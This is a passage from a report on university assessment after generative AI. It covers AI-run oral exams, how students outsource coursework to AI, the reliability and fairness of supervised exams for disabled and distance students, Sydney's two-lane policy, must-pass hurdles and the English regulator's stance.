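The grading cost excludes the voice service, which has a $99 monthly subscription. Adding one month's subscription for each class brings the cost to about $3 per student in autumn and $3.60 in spring. Ipeirotis and Rizakos compare this with roughly $750, or $21 per student, for two human graders for the autumn class. Writing a new exam also took them four to eight hours.

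Three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT) each scored the transcript on five criteria, read one another's scores and reasons, and then revised their own. All three gave the same score 29% of the time in autumn and 49% in spring before the exchange, and 74% and 86% after it. The higher agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since models that have seen each other's scores may converge on a wrong one. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge this risk, though they think the models' arguments show that they really reconsidered.

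It is still unclear how closely the models' grades agree with those of human markers. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 autumn exams themselves. The instructor's marks were close to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the lower scores after reading the evidence that the stricter models quoted. Because the instructor had read that evidence first, this acceptance isn't an independent check on the scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the comparison informal and say that a proper test would need examiners who hadn't seen the models' grades. They also haven't checked whether the scores are equally fair to different groups of students.

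The first version often asked several questions at once and interrupted students' thinking with "Are you there?" It was instructed to choose among eight cases at random but picked the same one in six of the first seven exams. Students found its voice, cloned from a professor's conference speech, aggressive, and one asked the designers to "make it less mean". Washington Square News (2026), NYU's student newspaper, reports that students thought the voice's intensity had affected their performance. For spring, the designers changed the voice, used code to choose cases, and had software catch multiple questions, which cut the share of the examiner's questioning turns that contained more than one question from 31% to 11%. More than half the students then felt they had enough time to think, up from 40%. But some still struggled to put their thoughts into English under pressure, and more complained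 that getting different questions was unfair.

NYU Stern says more than 1,000 students have taken an exam with the tool. By default, the tool holds each grade until the instructor releases it.

Challen and Zilles built a typed oral exam in which one model talks to the student while a second, hidden model keeps the marking scheme and decides what to ask about next. Only the hidden model has the answers, so a student can't coax them out of the interviewer. They tried it with a class of 11, at a median cost of 27 cents per attempt, and it didn't count towards grades. When another model re-marked 40 attempts from the transcripts, it gave the same grade only 35% of the time. The original system had awarded 20 top grades and the re-marker awarded two, mainly because the system had credited students for points that its own questions had supplied. The two researchers also marked ten transcripts and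 agreed on six. They now plan to base the grade on a second reading of the whole conversation and have an instructor look at cases where the two readings differ.

### Whether a student can pass an oral with AI

Schaffer tells students that they can't "AI your way through an oral exam". In a room with no devices, students can't have AI answer for them, because they have to respond within seconds while somebody watches. Smart glasses and earpieces could change this. Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026) judged in June that wearable AI was neither widespread nor very capable, but noted that seven million pairs of one brand of smart glasses had sold in the previous year.

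The claim is much weaker for exams held over video. A second program can listen to the question and put an answer on the screen, or read it into an earpiece. Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that they couldn't use their transcripts or webcam recordings to detect a fluent student who repeated such answers naturally. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between video and in-person orals, but this doesn't rule out that some students had help. For the purposes of this report, the Stern exam is therefore unsupervised, even though it is oral. Moving it to a test centre would largely solve the problem, and Challen and Zilles have already tried their typed version on locked-down university computers with a proctor present.

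Students can also use AI before the exam to write the work and rehearse a defence of it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a scripted answer fails after one or two follow-up questions, and that a student who has practised enough to answer any question has learned the material. This is mostly right for assessing understanding, provided that the questions vary. At the computing workshop, one teacher who shares the questions in advance reported that students who had done their own work answered within 30 seconds and knew where to look in their code, while the others spent the full ten minutes searching through it.

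As with the Bandura essay, though, a good defence doesn't show that the student could have produced the work. Another teacher at the workshop described a student who had clearly let AI write a program but could answer every question about it. The teacher felt the grade should be lower but couldn't say why. The other teachers thought that depended on whether the course allowed AI. If the grade certifies programming ability, the examiner should ask for a new feature and watch the student write it.

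## What supervised exams measure badly and whom they disadvantage

A student who adds a feature to a program in front of an examiner shows some ability to program, but the feature has to be small enough to write while the examiner waits. Every supervised task has a similar limit. According to Premise 5, true grades are worth the losses in validity, fairness and money. The size of those losses depends on what the grade certifies and how well the university runs its exams.

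### Abilities that take weeks to show

A final-year project might take a student 150 hours. A three-hour exam lasts 2% as long and leaves out some kinds of work that the project requires.

Examiners can give a history student two conflicting sources and ask which is more reliable. This tests judgement, but not the ability to find sources without being given a list. They can also ask the student to improve a badly organised draft. This tests editing, but other people's mistakes are easier to see than one's own. An 800-word answer written in an hour also doesn't test whether a student can keep a definition consistent over 10,000 words.

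Software projects are also hard to assess in an exam because the effects of a design decision appear late. A student who stores dates as plain text in the second week may not regret it until the eighth, when the program has to sort by them. A 50-minute exam is too short for a bad decision to cause such problems.

Departments can test parts of these abilities and infer the rest. This is reasonable if students who do the parts well usually do the whole well, but a department that has never checked whether they do is guessing.

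### Coursework and exams as predictors

Exam marks don't appear to predict later performance very well, so what they leave out matters. Gibbs and Simpson cite a review of 150 studies that found at best a slight relationship between exam results and adult achievement. They also report that first-degree results explained less than 10% of the variance in postgraduate performance, a correlation of about 0.3. Both findings are weaker evidence against exams than they seem. Universities accept mostly strong students for postgraduate study, and a narrow range of ability lowers the correlation.

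The direct comparisons are more useful. Coursework marks were better than exam marks at predicting what the psychology students still knew up to 13 years later, though that was one course. American college admissions provide far more data. *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year College Grade Point Average* (Kobrin et al., 2008) compared school grades, which reflect years of homework, projects and tests, with scores on the SAT, a supervised admission test. After adjustment for the narrow range of students admitted, the correlation with first-year college grades was 0.54 for school grades and 0.53 for the SAT. Combining the two raised it to 0.62, so each contained information that the other lacked.

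These results, and most of the evidence in Bengtsson's review of take-home exams, come from students who had to do their own homework. That includes the evidence that take-home exams test higher-order skills. It is good evidence for the value of coursework that students do themselves, but we can infer little from it about the coursework they hand in now. In the Chinese schools, the relationship between homework and exam scores reversed among many AI users.

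### Noisy marks and biased marks

The mark for a single exam essay depends partly on luck. The question may suit the student, the student may have slept badly, and another marker might have been kinder. Suppose that one essay has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in marks reflects lasting differences between students and half is chance. The formula that applied to oral questions, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the reliability of four comparable essays:

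(4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8

Suppose also that ability in the class averages 60 marks, with a standard deviation of 10. The error due to chance on one essay then also has a standard deviation of 10, so a student who deserves 60 will get between 50 and 70 about two thirds of the time. Averaging four essays halves the error and narrows that range to between 55 and 65, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. They cancel less well if the student writes all four essays on the same morning with a headache, which can lower all four marks.

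Outsourcing causes a different kind of error, which setting more essays doesn't remove. Suppose a student's unaided work deserves 50, but they hand in a model's essays, which average 70. One essay might get 62 and the next 77. With more essays, the student's average mark gets closer to 70, which is still 20 marks too high.

Suppose 30% of a class outsource every essay, whatever their ability, and a model's essays again average 70 with the same amount of luck. The table shows the correlation between students' average marks and their unaided ability.

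| Essays averaged | All supervised | Unsupervised, 30% of students outsourcing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Two supervised essays reach 0.82, which is better than any number of unsupervised ones. The limit for unsupervised work would rise to 0.90 if only 10% of students outsourced, but it would fall below 0.73 if weak students outsourced more than strong ones, which seems likely. The department couldn't detect the problem by checking whether its marks were consistent. Four unsupervised essays would have an apparent reliability of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.80 for supervised essays, because students who outsource also get consistent marks.

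Unsupervised marks may also be getting less consistent. According to *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI*, markers can disagree more with one another when they doubt who wrote an essay.

However, the figures in the supervised column hold only if a timed essay measures exactly the ability the grade certifies. If the grade is supposed to show that a student can sustain a long argument, and the ability to write timed essays has a correlation of only 0.8 with that, every figure in the column shrinks by a fifth. The limit is then 0.80, however many exams are added. Supervised exams are still the better evidence at that correlation, but if it were below about 0.73, coursework would be better even with 30% of the class outsourcing it. These numbers are invented, but a department has to make the same comparison. Supervised exams are clearly better for calculus but may not be for a research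 dissertation.

### Time pressure, anxiety and gender

An exam that many students can't finish measures their speed as well as their knowledge. The effect was modest on one large test, the SAT. In *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004) gave students more time per question. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points on a 200-to-800 scale (at most about a tenth of a standard deviation), and mathematics scores rose by less than 30 (at most about a quarter). Students with low scores gained nothing, and the gaps between men and women and between ethnic groups didn't change. These students were choosing answers to short questions, though, and time may matter more when students have to plan and write an essay.

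Students with more test anxiety also tend to get lower grades. *Psychological Correlates of University Students' Academic Performance* (Richardson, Abraham and Bond, 2012) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.24 between test anxiety and university grades. If marks have a standard deviation of 12, students whose test anxiety is one standard deviation above the mean will score, on average, about three marks below the mean.

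Anxious students may score three marks lower because they learn less before the exam, not because the exam underestimates what they know. Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod (2022) followed 309 medical students who were preparing for a major exam with software that tracked their knowledge. More anxious students learned less while preparing, but anxiety did not predict exam performance once knowledge was controlled for. If that is typical, extra marks for anxious students would make grades less accurate, and low-stakes practice during the term would help them more.

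The evidence on gender is mixed. In *Can Mixed Assessment Methods Make Biology Classes More Equitable?* (2017), Cotner and Ballen studied nine large introductory biology courses. Women scored lower than men in exams but not on the other graded work, and the gaps were smaller in courses that gave exams less weight. This doesn't establish which marks were more accurate, since the other work included group participation. John Richardson's 2015 review, *Coursework versus Examinations in End-of-Module Assessment*, found that students got higher marks in coursework than in exams, by a similar margin for men and women and for different ethnic groups. A return to exams may therefore disadvantage women in some courses but not in general.

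Woon's *Rethinking Exams in the Age of AI* describes universities moving away from traditional exams partly to reduce awarding gaps, which are differences in degree results between groups of students. Critics also argue that exams measure skill at taking tests. Universities that bring exams back should watch their awarding gaps. But a smaller gap is no longer good evidence that a course has become fairer, because it can also shrink when weaker students have a language model do their work.

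### Handwriting and second languages

Suppose two students have 40 minutes to handwrite an answer, one at 25 words a minute and the other at 15. The first can write 1,000 words and the second 600. If the question needs more than 600 words, the marker will see a less complete answer from the second student. Connelly, Dockrell and Barnett state their conclusion in the title of their 2005 paper, *The Slow Handwriting of Undergraduate Students Constrains Overall Performance in Exam Essays*.

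Markers don't necessarily penalise handwriting. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay if Others Word Process Theirs?* (Powers et al., 1994) found that handwritten versions of essays got higher scores than word-processed versions of the same essays. Markers may make allowances for a hurried script that they wouldn't make for a printed page. The Norwegian examiners discussed the opposite risk, that after years of take-home exams they might subconsciously mark students down for less polished prose. They tried to correct for it.

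A sudden change in assessment is hardest on students who have spent years preparing for a different kind. McConochie's *From coursework to exam halls* describes third-year English students at Bristol who had learned to write coursework and then found they faced exams. Most hadn't been in an exam hall since school. Cherwell reported that Oxford modern languages students already in their second and third years would take closed-book, handwritten finals instead of the online exams of recent years. Student representatives objected to the short notice and feared that exams would reduce knowledge to rote learning. The objection about notice is hard to answer, because a university can usually wait for a new intake unless it has reason to think that the current marks are seriously wrong.

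Students taking an exam in a second language lose time to reading before they start writing. If a one-hour exam includes 20 minutes of reading for a native speaker, a student who reads 30% more slowly needs nearly 29 minutes. That student has 31 minutes left to write instead of 40, and probably writes more slowly too.

Research has found no easy remedy for the disadvantage English learners face in exams. Kieffer and colleagues (2009), in *Accommodations for English Language Learners Taking Large-Scale Assessments*, pooled studies of seven adjustments, mostly to school tests in mathematics and science. Only English dictionaries or glossaries made a statistically significant difference, and they closed only a small part of the gap with native speakers. Shorter questions in plain English are still worth using. English learners aren't clearly better off with unsupervised work either, because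 some AI detectors wrongly flag their writing far more often than that of native speakers.

### Disabled students and extra time

Universities usually adjust exams for each disabled student individually. The University of Liverpool's *Exam arrangements for disabled students* lists additional time, a scribe, a small room and rest breaks as examples. An adjustment is supposed to remove an obstacle without changing the ability the exam measures. A scribe is fair in a history exam, for instance, but would defeat the purpose of a handwriting test.

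In *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities*, Sireci, Scarpati and Li (2005) reviewed the evidence on extra time and found that it tends to help all students, though it helps disabled students more. This makes it harder to justify giving 25% more time only to those who qualify, and students who should qualify may miss out because they have no diagnosis. The finding also suggests that many exams give everyone too little time.

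Students have to do extra work to get an exam adjustment. Massey University's *Extra assistance and alternative arrangements for exams* describes extra time and different formats for students who are injured, disabled or breastfeeding a young baby. The application deadline for second-semester exams in 2026 was 28 September, and students learn the outcome about three weeks before the exams. Massey tries to help students whose circumstances change after the deadline, and students with permanent conditions usually don't have to reapply each semester. A student whose condition varies from week to week has a harder time, because the exam may fall on a bad day. With a fortnight to write an essay, the same student could work around two bad days without applying for an adjustment.

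### Distance learners at Massey

Massey University, in New Zealand, has taught students at a distance for more than 60 years. Distance students made up 47.7% of its students in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Massey University*. This makes it a hard test of whether in-person exams can be fair to people who chose a university because they wouldn't have to travel to it.

Massey first tried supervising students through their webcams. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that in June 2024 about 400 students couldn't log on to their exams or were delayed in logging on, and that some saw other people's login details. Massey switched off its proctoring system for the rest of the exam period. The students' association said students should have the option of taking these exams in person.

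The vice-chancellor's July report to the council of Massey University (2026) lists the "reintroduction of in-person exams to maintain academic integrity" among developments in teaching. The academic board approved a Verified Assessment Policy later that month, according to Massey University's *Academic Board Agenda 26 August 2026 Part I* (2026). AcademicJobs' *Massey's Bold Move Back to Traditional Exams* says that many courses were to have in-person exams from the first semester of 2026. It describes complaints about the cost of travelling to exam centres and disabled students' uncertainty about their arrangements.

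Somebody asked for the documents behind the decision, including any analysis of its effects on distance and disabled students. Massey University (2026) replied on 25 June with a list of 22 documents, including student feedback, minutes of senior leadership meetings and an interim plan for secure exams in 2026–2027. The oldest is from January 2023, so the university had considered its exams for a long time. The reply itself contains no estimate of how many students would have to travel, how far or at what cost.

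The timetable adds to the burden. Massey University's *How to get your complete exam timetable* says that the university generally doesn't change exam dates. A student whose job clashes with an exam needs a formal letter from their employer, and a successful request normally moves the exam by no more than 24 hours. For a parent who works shifts and lives three hours from the nearest centre, two exams on different days could mean losing two days' pay and paying for childcare and a night in a motel.

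Disabled distance learners successfully completed 78.3% of their courses in 2023, compared with 86.1% for disabled students on campus, according to Massey University's *Disability Inclusion Action Plan 2024 2027*. The gap predates the in-person exams, but having to travel to them could widen it.

Some distance learners already have to travel. Massey University's *Assessment and examination regulations* allow courses to require attendance at laboratories, field trips or short blocks of teaching, and students who miss them without an exemption fail. Institutions can also hold exams closer to students. Open Polytechnic's *Exam dates and venue information* lists venues in New Zealand for in-person exams and explains how students can change their venue, although the dates are fixed. A university with many distance learners could hire local rooms, schedule each student's exams on adjacent days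 and help with travel costs.

### What halls and invigilators cost

Invigilation costs more per student in small rooms than in a large hall. At a hypothetical university, 20,000 students each take four exams a year, making 80,000 sittings. For 85% of these, one invigilator can watch 40 students for three hours, including setting up, which takes 5,100 hours in total. The other 15% are for students who need a small room and longer exams, with one invigilator for every five students for four hours. These sittings take 9,600 hours, nearly two thirds of the total. At £15 an hour, invigilation comes to about £220,000, or £2.76 per sitting.

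These ratios are invented, and the total leaves out rooms, scribes and administration. They do show that a university short of money will feel the pressure in its arrangements for disabled students. Staff may be harder to find than money. London Met's *Changes to Student Facing Policies* for 2026/27 replaces a promise that the registry "shall" provide central invigilators to cover any shortfall with a statement that this "may be possible". A university should know who will invigilate extra exams before it adds them.

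### Kelly Coate's objection

In November 2026, the Office for Students (OfS) published advice that Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) describes as a push for in-person exams. Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, objected within a week. The subheading of Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) summarises her objection, calling going analogue a poor test of students' skills.

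In the fuller, more careful quotation in *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* (Turner, 2026), Coate said that returning to in-person exams would be the worst thing to do "as a whole-institution approach". (The headline names the wrong regulator.) The case against that approach is strong. A university that replaced all its coursework with exams would lose its evidence of research and revision, disadvantage every slow writer and distant student, and spend a great deal on testing unaided ability in courses that don't certify it.

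Hardly anyone proposes this, though. The OfS encouraged presentations, oral exams and in-person tests but didn't require any of them. Rust notes that the OfS report used the word "traditional" only once. Of the 55 policy documents Ansari coded, just two promote secure assessment alone, while 31 promote more than one approach. Coate also said it was hugely disappointing that the OfS had even mentioned in-person exams as a possibly secure method. That criticism is much harder to defend, because a well-run exam room is more secure than a student's bedroom.

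Auckland University of Technology makes a better version of the objection in *Meaningful assessments equate to degrees that matter* (2026), which says that invigilated tests "are not the answer to AI concerns". The university says that 89% of its bachelor's graduates have had workplace experience. It also says that it assesses students in studios, laboratories and clinical placements, and on products they build for real clients. These tasks cover much of what an exam leaves out. But staff who watch a student nurse with a patient are also supervising an assessment, and the university itself says that staff must be able to observe students' learning. A campaign that a student prepares at home for a client is unsupervised, so a language model may have written it.

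The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* argues that universities can secure remote assessment by combining identity checks, online invigilation, controlled access to resources and human review. It also argues, rightly, that digital exams can be more accessible than pen and paper, which is a good reason to use computers in an exam room. But its claim about security is weaker after the experience of Massey and of the large testing bodies that have gone back to test centres. Remote supervision still makes sense as an exception for a student who can't travel, if a live proctor watches closely.

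### Making exams less unfair

Universities can fix some of these problems without giving up supervision. The most useful change is probably allowing much more time than most students need, such as two hours for a paper that takes a typical student 75 minutes. This helps slow readers, slow writers and students with undiagnosed conditions, and fewer students have to apply for extra time. Some students will still need more than two hours, or a quiet room, and longer bookings mean each hall can hold fewer exams a day. The time limit should stay tight only where speed is part of the job, as it is for a paramedic working out a dose.

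Typed exams avoid the problem of slow or illegible handwriting. From 2026, students in some law courses at Victoria University of Wellington type their final exams on their own laptops in a supervised room, according to the university's *Inspera Exam Platform*. AcademicJobs reports that some of the university's law courses had moved to handwritten exams only a year earlier. Universities should lend computers to students who don't own a reliable one, and let students write on paper if they prefer.

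A second sitting protects students from one bad day, but it can also help weaker students pass, depending on how the marks are combined. If the earlier exam, with its chance error of 10 marks, has a pass mark of 50, a student who deserves 55 has a 31% chance of failing one sitting. Counting the better of two marks cuts that to 10%, but it also raises the chance that a student who deserves 45 will pass from 31% to 52%. Averaging the two marks gives each student a 24% chance of the wrong result. A first-year course might sensibly count the better mark, since failing a capable student does more harm there than passing a weak one. A licensing body should average the marks or set a longer exam.

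More time and better keyboards mainly remove irrelevant obstacles. They don't help an exam test sustained research, which doesn't fit into a two-hour task.

### The cost to honest students

Unsupervised work is also unfair, in ways that are harder to see. If two students both deserve 60 but one hands in a model's essays and gets 70, the honest student can lose a scholarship to the other and never find out why. Coursework has spared poorer students the train fare to an exam, but Josh Freeman, the strategy manager at the OfS, says in Turner's account that some students can pay for more expensive AI services and may get better grades as a result.

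More accurate marks for other students don't make up for the harm that exams do to some, such as a disabled student who fails because the promised scribe never arrived. But the university knows which students asked for a scribe, how far each of them lives from the exam hall and who ran out of time, so it can book another room or offer another sitting. It can't help an honest student who lost a scholarship because others cheated on unsupervised work, because it doesn't know who that student is.

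## Combining supervised and open work across a course or degree

A university can reduce both kinds of unfairness by supervising only the work that has to certify what students have learned and letting them do the rest with whatever help they like. Honest students then lose less to classmates who outsource their essays, and students who are disabled or live far away have fewer exams to get to. The University of Sydney has gone furthest with this idea. Its two-lane policy classifies every graded task as either secure or open.

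### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney's *TL;DR*, a summary of the policy for staff, describes what the university wanted to change. In 2024 the university ran about 30,000 separate assessments, and around 15% were secure. When an assessment wasn't secure, or nobody had considered whether it was, the academics in charge banned AI about three quarters of the time, but they had no way to enforce most of those bans.

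The university changed its rules in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | New principles give supervised work the job of verifying learning and unsupervised work the job of encouraging it |
| Semester 1, 2025 | Students may use AI outside supervised exams and tests, unless the academic in charge forbids it |
| Semester 2, 2025 | Academics can no longer forbid or limit AI in open work |
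| 2027 | Students on online courses must attend supervised assessments in person |

*The Sydney Assessment Framework*, the university's list of permitted assessments, defines a secure task as one that staff supervise in person and where they can restrict devices such as smart glasses, rings and earpieces. The four kinds are final exams, tests during the semester, supervised tasks in class, and placements. They include laboratory practicals and oral exams as well as written papers. A written final exam must count for between 30% and 60% of the course mark. An ordinary tutorial quiz is open, so a teacher who wants to keep AI out of it has to run it as a secure task.

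Everything else is open, including essays, data analysis and dissertations. Students can use any AI tool for these if they acknowledge it, and teachers advise them on which uses will help them learn. Oral exams held over video are open too.

A secure task can still involve AI. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives the example of architecture students using image generators in a mock client meeting while an examiner watches. Teachers can also split one piece of work between the open and secure lanes. For example, a student can prepare a presentation with AI for an open mark, then answer questions about it in person for a secure mark.

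According to the University of Sydney's *Understanding assessments*, online students will be able to take exams on campus, at other universities, and at regional and international centres. Supervised online exams continue through 2026, so these students had some warning of the change to in-person exams.

### Why there is no middle lane

Staff at the University of Sydney have asked whether they can set traffic-light limits on AI in the open lane, for instance by allowing it for planning but not for drafting. The university says no, because "any unenforceable restriction damages assessment validity". Dawson and colleagues argue against limits that students will probably break, and Sydney has made that argument a rule.

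Teachers can still allow, restrict or ban AI in secure tasks, but they cannot limit it in open work, which students do unsupervised, according to a table in the University of Sydney's slides on the policy. In a supervised room, a teacher can therefore let students use a model to explain error messages but not to write code, as Barba and Stegner did in their conversational exam.

Staff have also asked why the university doesn't permit collusion and plagiarism by the same logic. The university answers that graduates will need to work well with AI, whereas nobody wants to train them in plagiarism. That explains why a university might welcome AI, but not why an unenforceable rule against AI damages validity while one against ghostwriters doesn't. A better answer is that a hidden ghostwriter does little harm if the open work counts for very little.

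### Other universities with two categories

The University of Bath has a similar policy. According to *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), Bath requires an assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free environment or to assume that students will use AI. On this description, Bath's closed category is narrower than Sydney's secure lane, since the architecture student's meeting doesn't obviously fit in it.

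The University of Glasgow has replaced its earlier guidance with two scenarios, one for supervised work and one for unsupervised. Its *Incoming GenAI Guidance for Assessment in Academic Year 2026/2027* kept the old rules in force until staff had marked everything set in the previous year, so students writing summer dissertations or preparing for August exams didn't have to change their working methods halfway through.

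Such policies are spreading. Wonkhe (2026), a British higher education news site, reported a shift from traffic lights to "open vs closed" assessment, based on interviews with leaders at more than 28 universities. In Australia, the University of Newcastle tells staff to treat any task without secure supervision as open (*Open Assessment*). Curtin University turned off Turnitin's AI detector on 1 January 2026 and doesn't let staff use other detectors. It calls banning AI in unsupervised work "inadvisable", a softer rule than Sydney's.

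### Verifying each outcome at least once

Supervising an assessment in every course would be expensive and may not be necessary. A university could instead make sure that every student has shown each essential outcome of the degree under supervision at least once before graduating. Sydney calls this program-level assessment.

Australian law is part of the reason. The Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), the national regulator, holds universities to its Threshold Standards. Standard 1.4.4 requires students to have demonstrated the learning outcomes of their whole degree by the time they complete it. In its guidance on AI, TEQSA adds that trustworthy judgements about learning need "multiple, inclusive and contextualised approaches", so it doesn't prescribe exams or two lanes.

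The University of Sydney's *Program level assessment design and the two-lane approach* (2024) reports that in the university's average course in 2024, clearly secure tasks carried about 14.5% of the marks and clearly insecure ones about 67.5%. The security of the rest was unclear. The university concluded that many of its degrees were probably "not compliant" with the law, because it couldn't show that graduates had met the outcomes. Flexible degrees are the hardest to fix, because students who graduate by collecting enough credits may have hardly any courses in common, and some may never take the course where an outcome is tested securely.

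A department can start by listing the learning outcomes and, for each one, finding a point that every student has to pass through. A history degree might have a plan like this invented one.

| Outcome | Open practice | Supervised check |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh conflicting sources | First-year essays | Two-hour exam on unseen sources, year 1 |
| Explain how historians disagree | Seminars and a reading journal | 20-minute oral, year 2 |
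| Research and sustain a long argument | Dissertation | 30-minute defence and a one-hour response to a new source, year 3 |
| Use AI critically in archival research | Group project | Two-hour session with AI allowed, year 3 |

The checks take less than six hours per student over three years. The third check, a defence, is the weakest because it can't show that students could have built the argument alone.

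Sydney suggests similar designs. Science students could develop laboratory skills in several open courses and then demonstrate them in a final research project with an oral exam and supervised skills tests. Literature students could complete a final piece of writing through several short supervised tasks and a conversation about it. The university recommends spreading secure tasks over the degree, perhaps one at the end of each year, so students don't discover a serious gap just before graduation.

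Planning assessment across a whole program can also reduce the total amount. Sydney cites Brunel University, where this approach cut the burden of summative assessment by two thirds. That figure measures workload and doesn't show whether the remaining marks were more accurate.

Someone has to coordinate supervised and open work across courses. At the workshop that Akbar and colleagues report on, one facilitator argued that the response to AI must cover the whole curriculum, because a teacher who changes one course alone gets all the complaints while students face different rules in other courses. Nobody there expected departments to agree quickly enough to help current students. The University of Sydney expects full alignment to take two or three years, starting with final-year courses, according to its *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence*. UNSW is moving faster. It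 calls compliance with TEQSA's requirements "an urgent priority" and wants secure assessment of all learning outcomes by the end of 2026. Its rule on verifying degree outcomes through secure assessment takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Checking each outcome at least once is a low standard. A single short test can be unreliable, and a student who passes in the first year may have forgotten the material by the third. A crucial outcome, such as a nurse's ability to calculate doses, needs more than one check, with at least one late in the degree.

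Standard 1.4.3 also requires that "grades awarded reflect the level of student attainment". Sydney argues that both standards apply only at the level of the degree or major. But students get grades for individual courses, and an employer who sees a high grade in a course with only open work will probably assume it reflects what the student can do. Verifying each outcome once can show that a graduate meets a minimum, but the other grades on the transcript could still be inaccurate.

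### How coursework can carry a student past an exam

Many courses already combine coursework with a supervised exam and average the two. This protects the pass mark much less than it seems to. If coursework counts for a share w of the total, the exam mark a student needs is

exam mark needed = (target − w × coursework mark) / (1 − w)

Suppose the pass mark is 40 and coursework written by a model gets 85. If coursework counts for 40% of the grade, it contributes 34 marks. The student needs six more to pass, and gets them by scoring 10 on the exam, which counts for the other 60%. The table also shows what the same student needs for a 70, the usual threshold for a first-class mark in Britain.

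| Weight of coursework | Exam mark needed to pass (40) | Exam mark needed for a first (70) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 68 |
| 20% | 29 | 66 |
| 30% | 21 | 64 |
| 40% | 10 | 60 |
| 50% | 0 | 55 |

Once coursework counts for more than about 47%, the student passes even with a blank exam paper. Reducing the weight helps, but as long as coursework counts at all, a student who scores above 40 on it can fail the exam and still pass the course.

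Sydney's rules allow the problem. The pass mark is 50, and a written exam can count for as little as 30%. A student who scores 85 on open work worth the other 70% has 59.5 marks before the exam.

### Must-pass components

The remedy is to require students to pass the supervised component, whatever their marks elsewhere. A student who gets 85 for coursework and 10 in the exam would then fail. Sydney calls such a component a hurdle task and expects many of its secure assessments to become hurdles.

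Hurdles also cause some honest students to fail. Suppose nobody in a class outsources any work. Exam marks average 58 with a standard deviation of 14, coursework averages 62 with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.5. If coursework counts for 40% and the department averages the marks, about 4% of students fail. If students also have to get 40 in the exam, about 10% fail. The extra failures are students whose coursework would otherwise have made up for a poor exam. Some of them don't know enough to pass, but others had a bad morning or write slowly. The Norwegian course suggests that failures can rise further when students also can't use their books in a supervised exam.

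The number of exams a student must pass matters as much as the pass mark. If exam marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier example of a single essay, a student who deserves 55 has about a 7% chance of failing any one exam with a pass mark of 40.

| Must-pass exams in the degree | Chance of failing at least one | Chance if each allows one resit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 2% |
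| 24 | 81% | 10% |

These figures assume that luck in one exam is independent of luck in the next. They are a strong argument for verifying outcomes across the degree instead of putting a hurdle in every course, and for always allowing a resit. With fewer hurdles, a university can make each exam longer and more reliable, and it needs to, because each failure then has more serious consequences. For example, a student who fails a final-year hurdle twice may lose a job offer as well as a mark.

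A hurdle at 40 also doesn't stop outsourced coursework from raising higher grades. If coursework counts for 40%, the student who outsourced it still gets a first with 60 in the exam, while a classmate who earns 60 in both gets a 60. To correct this, a department has to base the grade on supervised work and make the open work pass/fail, which some disciplines at Sydney were considering.

### What England's regulator wants

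The Office for Students and Advance HE, a membership body for universities, published their joint study of AI, *Making AI work for students* (Office for Students, 2026), on 11 November 2026. It draws on interviews, round tables, workshops and "listening events" with more than 300 students and staff between June and September. McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* that the participants came from at least 127 institutions and that 91 of them were students or student representatives.

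The findings match the earlier evidence that AI can do unsupervised work, that detectors are unreliable and that rules on its use are unenforceable. Participants described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and got similar marks to students who worked unaided, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). Some students felt pressured to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn.

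The Office for Students says that secure approaches will often work best, and warns that assessments using AI in realistic ways need careful design to remain valid. Josh Fleming, its director of strategy, went further than the report and called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment", but this is still much less than the wholesale return to traditional exams that Rust worried about.

Conversations with 300 people are good evidence of what students and staff have experienced, but not of how many marks are wrong or whether universities with more secure assessment mark more accurately. The regulator's preference depends on the reasoning in premises 2 and 3, which other evidence supports, rather than on a comparison of universities.

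The OfS also published guidance on how it will apply its existing quality rules. If it finds that a university isn't meeting them, it can impose conditions on the university's registration, fine it, or suspend its access to grants or student support funding. The government said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education*, that providers who fall below the standards could face regulatory action. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the two bodies behind the study, warn that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. A university is therefore unlikely to be fined next term for keeping some take-home essays, but it has reason to worry if whole degrees rest on them.

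McVitty finds most of the conclusions familiar and mainly objects that universities, which already know they have a problem, need examples of how to solve it and the money to do so. *The perfect storm*, a 2026 report on AI and assessment in Britain, notes that the formats universities are turning to can be among the most expensive, at a time when budgets are shrinking. The expense is another reason to supervise only a few well-chosen tasks.

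### Policy Exchange's stricter proposal

Policy Exchange, a British think tank, had asked for much more in August. It argued that unsupervised online exams already break the regulator's rules because students can use AI in them undetected. It wants the OfS and the Quality Assurance Agency, which advises on standards, to make universities show that their assessments resist AI, according to MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026).

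Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* reports that 70% of universities plan to keep unsupervised online exams, 55% of students say they have taken remote exams, and more than 90% have been assessed by take-home essays. To support the ban, Policy Exchange also points to employers who test graduates again, and gives the Solicitors Qualifying Exam as an example. But that exam was introduced in 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI can't have been the reason for it.

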